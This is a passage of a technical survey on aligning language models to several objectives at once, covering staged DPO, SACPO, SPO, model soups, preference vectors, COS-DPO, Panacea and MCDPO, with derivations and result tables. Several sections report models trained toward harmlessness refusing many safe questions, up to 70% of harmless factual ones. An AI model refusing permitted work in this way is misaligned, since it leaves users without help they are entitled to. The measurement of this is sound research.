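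Multiplying the two exponential factors adds the rewards, so swapping the stages gives the same policy as long as each objective keeps its own coefficient. Setting $\beta_i = \beta / w_i$ produces exactly $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$, the optimum for the weighted sum. If both stages use the same $\beta$, the result is the optimum for equal weights with a KL coefficient of $\beta/2$. Each further stage at the same $\beta$ weakens the overall penalty.

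If the second stage keeps the original reference model, its optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r_2/\beta_2)$, so the first stage has no effect on it. For example, suppose a model gives a full answer 80% of the time and otherwise refuses. A full answer earns one point of helpfulness, and a refusal earns one point of harmlessness. The table shows the share of full answers with $\beta = 0.5$ and weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness.

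| Order | After stage one | After stage two, stage-one model as reference | After stage two, original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness first | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Harmlessness first | 64% | 86% | 93% |

In the first row, the share of full answers falls from 93% to 86% even though training has worked perfectly. A drop in the first objective after the second stage may therefore reflect the trade-off set by the weights rather than forgetting.

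With the original reference, a short second stage would still leave traces of the first, because training starts from $\pi_1$. But the loss counteracts these traces by giving more weight to pairs in which stage one favored the response that the second dataset rejects. If that response has an implicit reward lead of 1, the pair starts stage two with a gradient weight of 0.73, compared with 0.5 for every pair when $\pi_1$ is the reference.

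Training in stages also avoids the distortion in summed losses. Two stages with coefficients of $\beta/w_i$ target the same combined log-odds as scalarization, without a reward model. In the ideal case, staged training also matches MODPO with an implicit margin. A first stage on harmlessness with coefficient $\beta/(1-w)$ produces the geometric mixture that MODPO uses as its effective reference, and the second stage is identical. But MODPO can reuse one harmlessness model for every weighting, while staged training needs a new first stage for each weighting if $\beta$ is to stay fixed.

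*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) proves the multiplication result for any number of stages and for any convex loss that depends only on differences between log-ratios, which includes both DPO and IPO. The proof assumes that each dataset determines the reward difference between any two responses to any prompt. Real datasets fall far short of this. If the harmlessness data contain no recipe requests, the second stage's loss does not constrain the model's responses to them, and the model's behavior on those requests depends on how the network generalizes.

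### Stepwise alignment under a safety constraint

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) built a method called SACPO on this result in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. They start from the problem of maximizing helpfulness subject to a minimum level of safety, and show that its solution is the helpfulness-trained policy multiplied by $\exp(\lambda g/\beta)$, where $g$ is the safety reward and $\lambda$ the Lagrange multiplier. SACPO therefore trains on helpfulness with coefficient $\beta$, then on safety with coefficient $\beta/\lambda$, using the first model as the reference. Each further safety objective adds a stage. The constrained method of Du and colleagues, published a year later, ends with the same second stage.

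Because the stages are separate, they can use different data and losses. Wachi and colleagues tried DPO and KTO, a loss that only needs each response to be labeled as desirable or undesirable. A developer can also check the model between stages, or start from an open model that someone else has already aligned. MODPO's margin models can score any response, so Wachi and colleagues overstate the difference between the methods when they say that MODPO needs responses characterized on both objectives for each prompt.

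The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weak point because adjusting it during training requires repeated, noisy measurements of the model's safety. Wachi and colleagues instead trained models at a range of values of $\beta/\lambda$ and compared them. They also prove bounds on how far the result can fall short in helpfulness and safety, assuming that rewards are linear in known features. Both bounds contain a factor of $\exp(2\Gamma/\beta)$, where $\Gamma$ combines the uncertainty in the two rewards with the error in $\lambda$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a $\Gamma$ of only 0.5 makes this factor about 22,000, so the bounds guarantee little in practice.

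P-SACPO, a variant that needs less compute, trains one safety stage with a deliberately large multiplier $\bar\lambda$, then averages the resulting model's parameters with those of the helpfulness-trained model. If averaging parameters averaged log-probabilities, giving the safer model a share $q$ would yield the optimum for $\lambda = q\bar\lambda$, with the helpfulness reward still at full weight. Averaging a model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on safety would reduce the weight on both rewards, which may be why P-SACPO did better than this simpler average in experiments.

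Those experiments used a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and the PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. Training with DPO on helpfulness and then on safety greatly improved harmlessness and slightly reduced helpfulness. Using KTO for the helpfulness stage also worked well, but using it for the safety stage gave much worse results, and Wachi and colleagues could not identify why. They measured helpfulness on 129 benign prompts and safety on 83 provocative ones, because GPT-4 had overrated the helpfulness of safety-trained models when both scores came from provocative prompts. Since the two scores come from different prompts, a model can do well on both by distinguishing benign prompts from provocative ones.

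Reversing the order produced broadly comparable models, with some gaps. The most noticeable gap appeared after training on safety first and then on helpfulness with $\beta/\lambda = 0.01$. Wachi and colleagues suggest optimization error or limited model capacity as causes, but a difference in coefficients is a simpler explanation. That run used 0.01 for both objectives, whereas every run that began with helpfulness used 0.1 for helpfulness. The theory predicts the same policy only when each objective has the same coefficient in both orders, so the gap is not evidence against the theory.

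### Sequential Preference Optimization

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, add explicit protection for earlier objectives. In each round, their method, SPO, maximizes the new objective's reward while limiting the KL divergence from the previous round's model and keeping the average reward on every earlier objective above a threshold. For two objectives the solution is

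$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha\, r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ plays the role of the multiplier. The developer fixes it in advance in the main experiments, so the thresholds never enter the calculation.

Let $\Delta_1$ be how far the first round shifted the log-ratio toward the response preferred on the second objective, and $\Delta_2$ the further shift in the second round. The loss is

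$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_2 - \alpha\beta\Delta_1)\big]$$

This is the kind of margin MODPO uses. Here the margin is the first round's implicit reward, and the reference is the first round's model. The gradient on a pair has weight $\sigma(\alpha\beta\Delta_1 - \beta\Delta_2)$, so conflicting pairs get weaker updates, as in MODPO. At the experiments' setting of $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, the initial effect is small. If the first round's implicit reward is higher by 1 for the rejected response, the initial weight falls from 0.5 to 0.475. If it is higher by 10, the weight falls to 0.27.

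SPO's ideal target differs little from that of plain sequential DPO. Substituting the first round's optimum into the formula shows that the final policy is optimal for $(1+\alpha)r_1 + r_2$, which at $\alpha = 0.1$ puts 52% of the weight on the first objective instead of 50%. With four rounds, each objective gains another $\alpha$ in every later round, so the relative weights are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. The order therefore matters in SPO by design, with the first objective getting the most weight.

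In the experiments, the difference was much larger than this suggests. Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on helpfulness and then harmlessness. They used comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and added refusals to sharpen the conflict between the two goals. GPT-4 scored the responses. The first column of win rates compares SPO with plain sequential DPO, which is SPO with $\alpha = 0$.

| Model and test set | SPO against sequential DPO | SPO against DPO on merged labels |
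|---|---|---|
| 7B, HH-helpful | 81.5% | 87.3% |
| 7B, AlpacaEval | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| 7B, HH-harmless | 41.9% | 57.7% |
| 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 40.5% | 55.4% |
| 13B, HH-helpful | 81.5% | 59.9% |
| 13B, AlpacaEval | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| 13B, HH-harmless | 57.5% | 58.6% |
| 13B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 54.3% | 60.0% |

Over five passes through the harmlessness data, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with sequential DPO refused between 31% and 63% of 200 safe questions, while the SPO model refused none. At 13 billion parameters, sequential DPO lost even on the harmlessness tests, because its answers were extremely simple and the score also covers how well the model understands the request and the quality of its language.

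The data, rather than forgetting, may explain part of this. If refusals always win on harmlessness, the Bradley-Terry model puts no limit on their reward advantage, so any weighted sum of the rewards eventually favors refusing. When SPO was trained on the original dataset, which lacks the added refusals, with harmlessness first, it again did best on the first objective, winning about 77% of comparisons on the harmlessness tests and 53% to 56% on the helpfulness tests.

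A second test gives clearer evidence of forgetting. Lou and colleagues defined four artificial objectives, each met by including a particular token. In each round's data, the token for that round appeared in the preferred response, and the other three appeared at random in 10% of responses, whether preferred or not. The later labels therefore did not depend on the earlier tokens, and ideal training in rounds two to four would not have changed how often the model produced them.

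| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |

Plain sequential DPO lost almost everything except the last objective, even though it used the previous model as its reference. This is probably because the data did little to preserve the earlier behavior. By the fourth round, an ideal policy produces responses containing three special tokens, but hardly any response in the data contains all three. SPO's margin partly made up for this, but the model produced the final token less often.

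The gap was smaller with real objectives. After four rounds covering four objectives from HelpSteer2, SPO beat sequential DPO in 55% to 58% of comparisons on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and tied with it on verbosity.

### How much the second stage costs the first objective

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They ran sequential DPO in both orders on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original parameters. Each stage made one pass through the data with $\beta = 0.3$. The second stage used the first stage's model as its reference, the setup in which rewards should add.

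The datasets differ in how their objectives relate. HH-RLHF has separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that share fewer than 1% of their prompts. Bhandari and colleagues took verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2. PKU-SafeRLHF also covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but many of its harmlessness comparisons contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. They took instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback, where the same response is usually preferred on both.

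The main measure is the reward margin, the average of $\beta$ times the log-ratio difference on held-out pairs, always relative to the original model. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin fell from 0.925 to 0.707 after helpfulness training. With the order reversed, the helpfulness margin fell 69%, from 0.731 to 0.228.

Bhandari and colleagues describe this as partial forgetting. Their figures could also be used to test the multiplication result, but they do not do this. If the result holds, the log-ratios of the stages add, and the final margin on a set of pairs should equal the sum of the margins that each stage produces alone. Each objective came first in one of the orders, so all the single-stage margins are available.

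| Objective | Trained on it alone | Trained on the other alone | Sum | Trained on both, this one first | Trained on both, this one last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
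| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

Thirteen of the 16 final margins are within 15% of the sum, and the other three are within 27%. The 69% drop in helpfulness on HH-RLHF is almost exactly what the sum predicts. Training on helpfulness last hardly helped, and the margin ended at 0.283. Most of the loss comes from combining two conflicting objectives, and reordering the stages would not recover it.

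The same interpretation applies to UltraFeedback, where Bhandari and colleagues report positive transfer. The two objectives agree, so the two stages train the model on nearly the same preference twice, and the margins roughly double. The model moves about twice as far from its starting point, as if $\beta$ had been halved, but it ranks few additional pairs correctly.

The next table gives relative accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which training shifted the model toward the preferred response. The untrained model scores 50% by definition.

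| Objective | Trained on it alone | Trained on the other alone | Trained on both, this one first | Trained on both, this one last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 67.0% | 41.1% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 66.1% | 38.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 86.1% | 45.3% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 66.0% | 51.2% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 95.6% | 73.5% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
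| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 67.3% | 51.4% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 85.1% | 85.8% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 82.4% | 84.3% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Training on an objective last usually helps that objective, but never by more than 3.8 points. The order matters less than which other objective the model trains on. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding harmlessness lowered helpfulness by about nine points in either order, even though the average helpfulness margin rose. The average can rise this way if large gains on some pairs outweigh small losses on many others. Both stages used the same $\beta$, but harmlessness produced margins ten times as large, so the two objectives did not influence the model equally.

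Averages also don't show which preferences change. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the per-token margin stayed the same or grew for only 39% of the helpfulness pairs, and the largest drops were among the quarter of pairs that the model had ranked most confidently. On UltraFeedback, the most confidently ranked quarter gained the most.

Bhandari and colleagues looked for the cause of the changes by comparing the second stage's gradients with gradients for the first objective. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.007 to 0.028, so they concluded that direct opposition is probably not the main cause. These measurements are weak evidence because small-batch gradients are noisy, and in 84 million dimensions noise pushes cosines toward zero. If the gradients were equally long, a true cosine of −0.007 would also imply a loss on the old objective of roughly 1% of the gain on the new one,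 but the helpfulness margin fell by about half as much as the harmlessness margin rose.

They also found that the second stage moved the LoRA matrices at right angles to their position after the first stage. That position mostly reflects LoRA's random starting values. Untrained matrices of this size, with the standard initialization, would have a length of about 48.9, and the measured lengths after the first stage were 48.8 to 49.4.

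### Whether the order matters

Tamine and colleagues directly tested the effect of training order. They wanted to find out how much each data source contributes to an aligned model, which would normally require training a separate model for every combination of sources. If the effects of successive training stages add up, the log-probabilities for any combination can be calculated from models trained on one source each, so nine sources require nine training runs instead of 511.

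One study divided UltraFeedback into nine sources by where the prompts came from and trained four models, ranging from 135 million to about 4 billion parameters. For combinations of three, six and nine sources, the researchers tried three training orders and measured how much the resulting models differed in their log-probability gaps on 512 held-out pairs. For comparison, they ran one order three times with different random seeds. The differences between orders were at most twice the differences between these repeated runs, and predictions from the single-source models were equally close.

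This does not contradict the large drops on HH-RLHF, because the two papers measure different things. Bhandari and colleagues compare the model before and after its second stage, while Tamine and colleagues compare finished models trained on the same data in different orders. When finished models are compared on HH-RLHF, order also has a modest effect, with harmlessness at 0.707 for one order and 0.609 for the other. Bhandari and colleagues used only one random seed, so they cannot say whether that gap exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

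The data probably explain any remaining difference. The reference model does not, because both papers update it at each stage. All nine of Tamine and colleagues' sources label the highest-rated response as the winner, so none of them opposes another, and the sources were built so that their prompts do not overlap. Their main experiments also use IPO, which gives each pair a finite target. DPO's result on pairs with a single label depends more on when training stops, which could make order matter more. They repeated the test with DPO on only their two smallest models and found a similar pattern. Nobody has yet run their test with repeated seeds on strongly conflicting objectives or on models with 8 billion or more parameters.

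### Stages compared with mixed training

Tamine and colleagues also trained their smallest model once on the pooled data, using IPO with the original model as the reference throughout. The table compares the result with that of training in stages. The second column gives the largest average difference between the two procedures in log-probability gaps, and the third gives the largest difference between repeated runs of the same procedure.

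| Number of sources | Stages against pooled | Repeated runs | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 3.0% |

Sequential and pooled training produced nearly the same rankings, but the difference grew with the number of datasets. One possible reason is that pooled training applies a single KL penalty toward the original model, while each stage of sequential training applies its penalty toward the model produced by the previous stage. When several datasets express the same preference, sequential training therefore counts it repeatedly. The two procedures should differ more when objectives conflict, because pooled training averages the preference probabilities while sequential training adds the rewards.

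The only comparison here with conflicting objectives is Lou and colleagues' test of SPO against DPO trained on merged labels, and SPO won on every test set. That baseline is a poor stand-in for mixed training because Lou and colleagues ranked the more harmless response first and chose the winner at random when both were harmless, whereas safe-first labeling would have used the helpfulness labels to choose between two harmless responses. Bhandari and colleagues did not train a mixed model.

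A fair test would train both ways on the same conflicting pairs, at several weightings and with matched KL divergence. Without matching, a staged model could score better or worse simply because it had moved further from the original. Until someone runs this test, the strongest argument for mixing is the practical one that every batch contains examples of every objective, so the model never trains on thousands of pairs without an example of the behavior it is supposed to keep. Sequential DPO lost its first three tokens in that situation.

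## One model per weighting or one model for all weightings

Mixed training and training in stages both produce a model for one weighting. If users want different trade-offs, a developer can train a separate model for each weighting, as Zhou and colleagues do with MODPO. The developer can use less compute by training one model per objective and combining the models' parameters afterwards. The developer can also train a single model that takes the weighting as an input, so users can change the trade-off without further training.

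### How many models each approach needs

A grid with steps of 0.1 has $\binom{n+9}{n-1}$ weightings for $n$ objectives, because that is the number of ways to divide ten tenths among them.

| Objectives | One model per weighting | DPO soups | Preference vectors | Weighting as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 66 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 286 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

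DPO soups and preference vectors both combine models. MODPO's implicit margin models don't add to the number of models needed for one model per weighting if they use the same $\beta$ as the policies, because they also serve as the policies for a weight of 1.

A coarser grid with steps of 0.2 reduces the count for five objectives from 1,001 models to 126, but it may skip the trade-off a user wants.

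### DPO soups

DPO soups start from one fine-tuned model, train a copy on each objective with DPO, and average the copies' parameters using the user's weights:

$$\theta_{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta_i$$

Averaging the parameters of two networks does not always produce a compromise between their behaviors. If a network's output were the product of two parameters, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would both give 1, but their average, (0, 0), would give 0. DPO soups rely on the fine-tuned copies staying close enough to their shared starting point that outputs change almost linearly with the parameters.

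If log-probabilities did change linearly, the soup would hit the right target. Each single-objective model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$ at its optimum, so averaging their log-probabilities gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

which is $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$. This would avoid the distortion in DPO loss weighting, because each model fits only one set of preferences.

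Even in this ideal case, the match does not hold when text is generated token by token. Suppose one model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At equal weights, both geometric means are 0.3, which add up to 0.6. The combined model must rescale them to sum to one, which raises both by two thirds. Responses that avoid this choice don't get that boost, so the soup favors responses that pass through points where the models disagree.

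In *COS-DPO* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025), Ren, Xiao and colleagues compared soups with separately trained models at 11 weightings of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF. The soups' hypervolume was 4% higher than that of separate loss-weighted models on GPT-2 but 15% lower on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, where some mixing proportions failed badly. On a web-search ranking task with five objectives, it was 11% lower. The loss from averaging can therefore be small or large, and a developer has to test the mixtures to find out.

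### Preference vectors

Liang and colleagues train two models per objective, one on the recorded comparisons and one on the same comparisons with every label reversed. The difference between the two sets of parameters is the preference vector $\phi_i = \theta_i^{+} - \theta_i^{-}$. The developer adds the vectors to the base model, each with its own coefficient:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \eta_i\,\phi_i$$

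Unlike weights, the coefficients do not need to sum to one. They can also be negative, which is useful for objectives such as verbosity that some users want less of. Combining the vectors takes seconds, and adding an objective requires training two more models but no changes to the others.

With both coefficients set to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o gave the combined model 6.1 for helpfulness and 8.0 for harmlessness. Reward Soup, which averages models trained with PPO, scored 5.8 and 8.6. In a human evaluation, preference vectors won 78% of comparisons on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness, against 38% and 59% for Reward Soup. No baseline was a set of models trained separately at several weightings, so these results do not measure how much merging itself reduces quality.

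The reversed-label models seem to help. When Liang and colleagues left them out, the harmlessness score from a reward model fell from 3.25 to 1.27 on Llama-3.1-8B and also dropped on the other two models they tested. Some of this effect may come from step size. Subtracting the reversed-label model makes the step about 1.8 times as long, given the cosine similarities they measured between the two directions and assuming both models moved equally far. A fairer test would lengthen the step without subtraction to match.

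DPO suits this kind of arithmetic because it produces almost the same vector with different random seeds. Across three seeds, the DPO vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.21 to 0.26 for PPO vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model built with PPO vectors scored higher on both objectives, but it refused 70% of harmless factual questions, compared with 10% for the DPO model.

### COS-DPO

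COS-DPO, which Ren and colleagues first called *HyperDPO*, trains one model for all weightings. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a weighting $\mathbf{w}$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one.
2. Feed $\mathbf{w}$ into small networks that produce two matrices, and multiply the matrices to get a mask.
3. Multiply the mask, entry by entry, with a trainable block of eight virtual tokens. The model reads these like word embeddings, although they correspond to no words.
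4. Put the masked block in front of the prompt and compute one DPO loss per objective.
5. Add up the losses using the same $\mathbf{w}$, and update the prefix, the small networks and the LoRA matrices.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COS}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \text{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \mathbf{w});\,\mathcal{D}_i\big)\right]$$

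COS-DPO uses $\mathbf{w}$ in both the loss and the policy, whereas lambda-weighted DPO uses it only in the loss. At every $\mathbf{w}$, a sufficiently flexible COS-DPO model would match a separate model trained with loss weighting at that $\mathbf{w}$. It also shares loss weighting's flaw of averaging preference probabilities, so it doesn't target $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$.

The parameter $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ controls how often each weighting is drawn during training. With two objectives and $\boldsymbol{\alpha} = (1, 1)$, all weightings are equally likely, and 20% of draws put more than 0.9 on one objective. At $(0.2, 0.2)$, about 67% do. Ren and colleagues got broader fronts with smaller values. On the ranking task, hypervolume was also slightly lower, probably because the model was trained less on weightings in the middle. On language models, hypervolume did not consistently fall.

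**Changing the temperature after training.** Ren and colleagues call $\beta$ the temperature. A user can change it without retraining, because the loss depends only on $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Multiplying $\beta$ by $c$ therefore has the same effect as dividing the optimal log-ratio by $c$:

$$\log \pi_{c\beta}(y \mid x, \mathbf{w}) = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{c}\log \pi_{\beta}(y \mid x, \mathbf{w}) + \text{a term in } x \text{ and } \mathbf{w}$$

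Suppose there are two possible responses and training raised one of them from 20% to 80%. Doubling $\beta$ afterwards brings it back to 50%.

A second version also takes a separate $\beta$ for each objective as input, so the user can adjust how strongly the model departs from the reference on each one. This version needed a deeper network to work well. Ren and colleagues tested both kinds of temperature control only on ranking, where the model scores a fixed list of web pages. A language model would have to run alongside its reference model, and rescaling each next-token distribution would only approximate the formula for whole responses.

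**Experiments.** The table shows hypervolume at 11 weightings, with the ranking figures multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Ranking, five objectives | GPT-2 | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, loss weighting | 1.65 | 0.177 | 0.169 |
| DPO soups | 1.47 | 0.184 | 0.143 |
| MODPO | 1.26 | not in the main results | not run |
| COS-DPO | 2.04 | 0.194 | 0.169 |

COS-DPO performed best in the ranking and GPT-2 experiments. On Alpaca-7B, it matched the models trained separately for each weighting and took about as long to train as one of them. MODPO's training on GPT-2 was unstable when the main objective's weight was near zero, as expected, because MODPO divides by that weight. Ren and colleagues suspect that MODPO also works poorly with the virtual tokens they added to every baseline.

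The Alpaca-7B result gives little basis for choosing between COS-DPO and separate models at this size. Its hypervolumes are computed from DPO losses on the two objectives, with a reference point of 1.1 on each. An untrained model has a loss of 0.69 on both, which gives a hypervolume of 0.166. COS-DPO and the separate models beat that by only 2%, and the soups fall below it. Training may still have helped, because a model can rank more pairs correctly and still have a higher loss if it gives large margins to the pairs it ranks wrongly. The test also doesn't measure the quality of generated responses.

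### Panacea

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the weights inside the added matrices instead of in front of the prompt. Panacea writes the LoRA addition to each frozen matrix $W_0$ as a sum of simple matrices $u_i v_i^\top$, each with its own multiplier:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top + s\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, u_{k+j}\, v_{k+j}^\top$$

The first $k = 8$ terms capture what the objectives have in common. Each remaining term belongs to one objective and is multiplied by the user's weight for that objective and by a scale $s$, which is learned separately for each matrix. As in COS-DPO, each training step samples a weighting and uses it in both the model and the loss.

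Panacea's parameters change linearly with $\mathbf{w}$, so it interpolates between parameters just as soups do. But Panacea trains at points throughout the range, while soups train only at the ends. If Panacea does better at intermediate weightings, then soups do worse there because their intermediate mixtures weren't trained, not because they interpolate parameters.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on BeaverTails with reinforcement learning and DPO. For the DPO runs, they measured the share of held-out comparisons on which training had shifted the model toward the preferred response.

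| Starting model and training method | Hypervolume, soups | Hypervolume, Panacea |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO, three objectives | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Llama 1 7B, reinforcement learning | 517 | 915 |
| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 519 | 840 |

Panacea's lead is large with reinforcement learning but only 1% to 6% with DPO. On Llama 1, replacing the weighted sum of DPO losses with a rule that focuses on the worst weighted objective gave 0.317, slightly below the soups.

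Panacea, trained with reinforcement learning on Llama 1, produced a better front than 11 separately trained models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one objective helped the model learn the other. They did not run the 11-model comparison with DPO, so the result is not evidence that a shared model beats separate DPO models.

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning for up to ten attributes, including humor, formality and conciseness. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated example responses with each attribute, and Panacea minimized a weighted sum of the fine-tuning losses. With ten attributes and 715 weightings, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12, compared with 0.01 for soups. Hypervolume favors Panacea in this test because it is calculated from the same losses that Panacea minimizes. Minimizing a weighted sum of fine-tuning losses also doesn't necessarily blend the attributes. With equal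 weights for humor and formality, the best policy would produce a humorous response half the time and a formal one the other half.

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea can recover the whole Pareto front, but they assume that the model reaches the optimum for every weighting. This assumption is the main thing a developer would need to check for a model with a few added parameters per objective.

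### Weights and target scores in the prompt

The user's choice can also go into the prompt, which requires no change to the network. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) combines DPO with target scores for each objective, such as 5 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. A target sets the level a response should reach, unlike a weight, which sets how much an objective counts when it conflicts with another. Targets are easier to interpret, but some combinations are impossible, such as top scores on both objectives when a user asks for a private address. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) also puts scores in the prompt but trains with supervised fine-tuning instead of preference comparisons.

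*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduced multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), which puts the weights in the prompt. The method is online because the current policy generates new responses during training, and DPO trains the policy on comparisons between them.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts. They report better results than reinforcement learning and parameter interpolation. Online sampling already improves DPO with a single objective, so outperforming merged models trained offline would not show that conditioning is better than merging.

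### Conditioning on the outcome of each comparison

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies a variant to image generation. Its method, MCDPO, gives the model a list of outcomes instead of weights. For two images $y_1$ and $y_2$, the entry $\gamma_i$ is 1 if $y_1$ is better on objective $i$, −1 if it is worse and 0 if they tie. Training favors $y_1$ when the model receives $\gamma$, and $y_2$ when it receives $-\gamma$.

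Suppose $y_1$ is more attractive than $y_2$ but matches the prompt less well. The model learns to favor $y_1$ under the condition "win on attractiveness, lose on prompt match" and $y_2$ under the reverse condition. The two labels no longer contradict each other because they apply under different conditions. At inference, a user can ask for a win on every objective or only some.

Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 180,000 pairs with five objectives: the original human label and four automatic scores. The table shows average win rates against the untrained model on six automatic measures, four of which were also training objectives.

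| Training data | DPO | MCDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Only pairs without conflicts | 78.7% | not run |
| Only conflicting pairs | 59.0% | 77.0% |

The conditioned model therefore learned a great deal from conflicting pairs, whereas DPO learned much more from pairs without conflicts. No one has shown that the same holds for text. MCDPO's inputs are also less precise than a weighting, since a user can ask for a win or a tie but not for 60% of one objective and 40% of another. Stronger guidance during image generation can amplify a chosen outcome, which gives some finer control.

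Jang and colleagues argue that the loss recovers the true combined reward for each condition. Their argument assumes noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, but in MCDPO the condition already determines which image wins. Since the same pair never gets the opposite label under the same condition, the loss keeps falling as the model favors the winner more strongly. The model can therefore learn from the labels which changes count as improvements, but not how large those improvements are.

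In the same experiments, Jang and colleagues trained a separate conditional model for each of the five objectives and merged them. The merged model's average win rate was 63%, compared with 81% for the single model trained on all five. For how well images matched their prompts, the merged model's win rate was 32%, while the models it combined had scored around 49%.

### Where sharing fails

A conditioned model can learn to produce nearly the same output whatever weighting it is given. In Panacea, the multipliers for the shared terms were mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01, so raw weights such as 0.5 would be far too large beside them, while heavily shrunken weights would have almost no effect. Zhong and colleagues tried fixed scales from 1 down to 0.00001, and all gave much worse Pareto fronts than the learned scale. Soups can fail in a similar way. With three objectives and reinforcement learning,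 most soups clustered in one corner of the plot, so changing the weights hardly changed the result.

Steering a model can also work better for one objective than for another. When Jang and colleagues steered MCDPO toward attractiveness alone, its win rate on attractiveness rose from 92% to 96%. Steering it toward prompt match alone raised its win rate on prompt match only from 58% to 59%.

**Interference between objectives.** When objectives share parameters, improving one can worsen another. MCDPO randomly hides some outcomes during training to stop easy objectives from dominating. Without this step, attractiveness rose to 96%, but prompt match fell to 49%. Preference vectors also interfere with one another, even though each comes from separate training. The table shows reward-model scores on Llama-3.2-3B as Liang and colleagues added vectors for psychological support and honesty.

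| Vectors added to the base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Psychological support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same two and psychological support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

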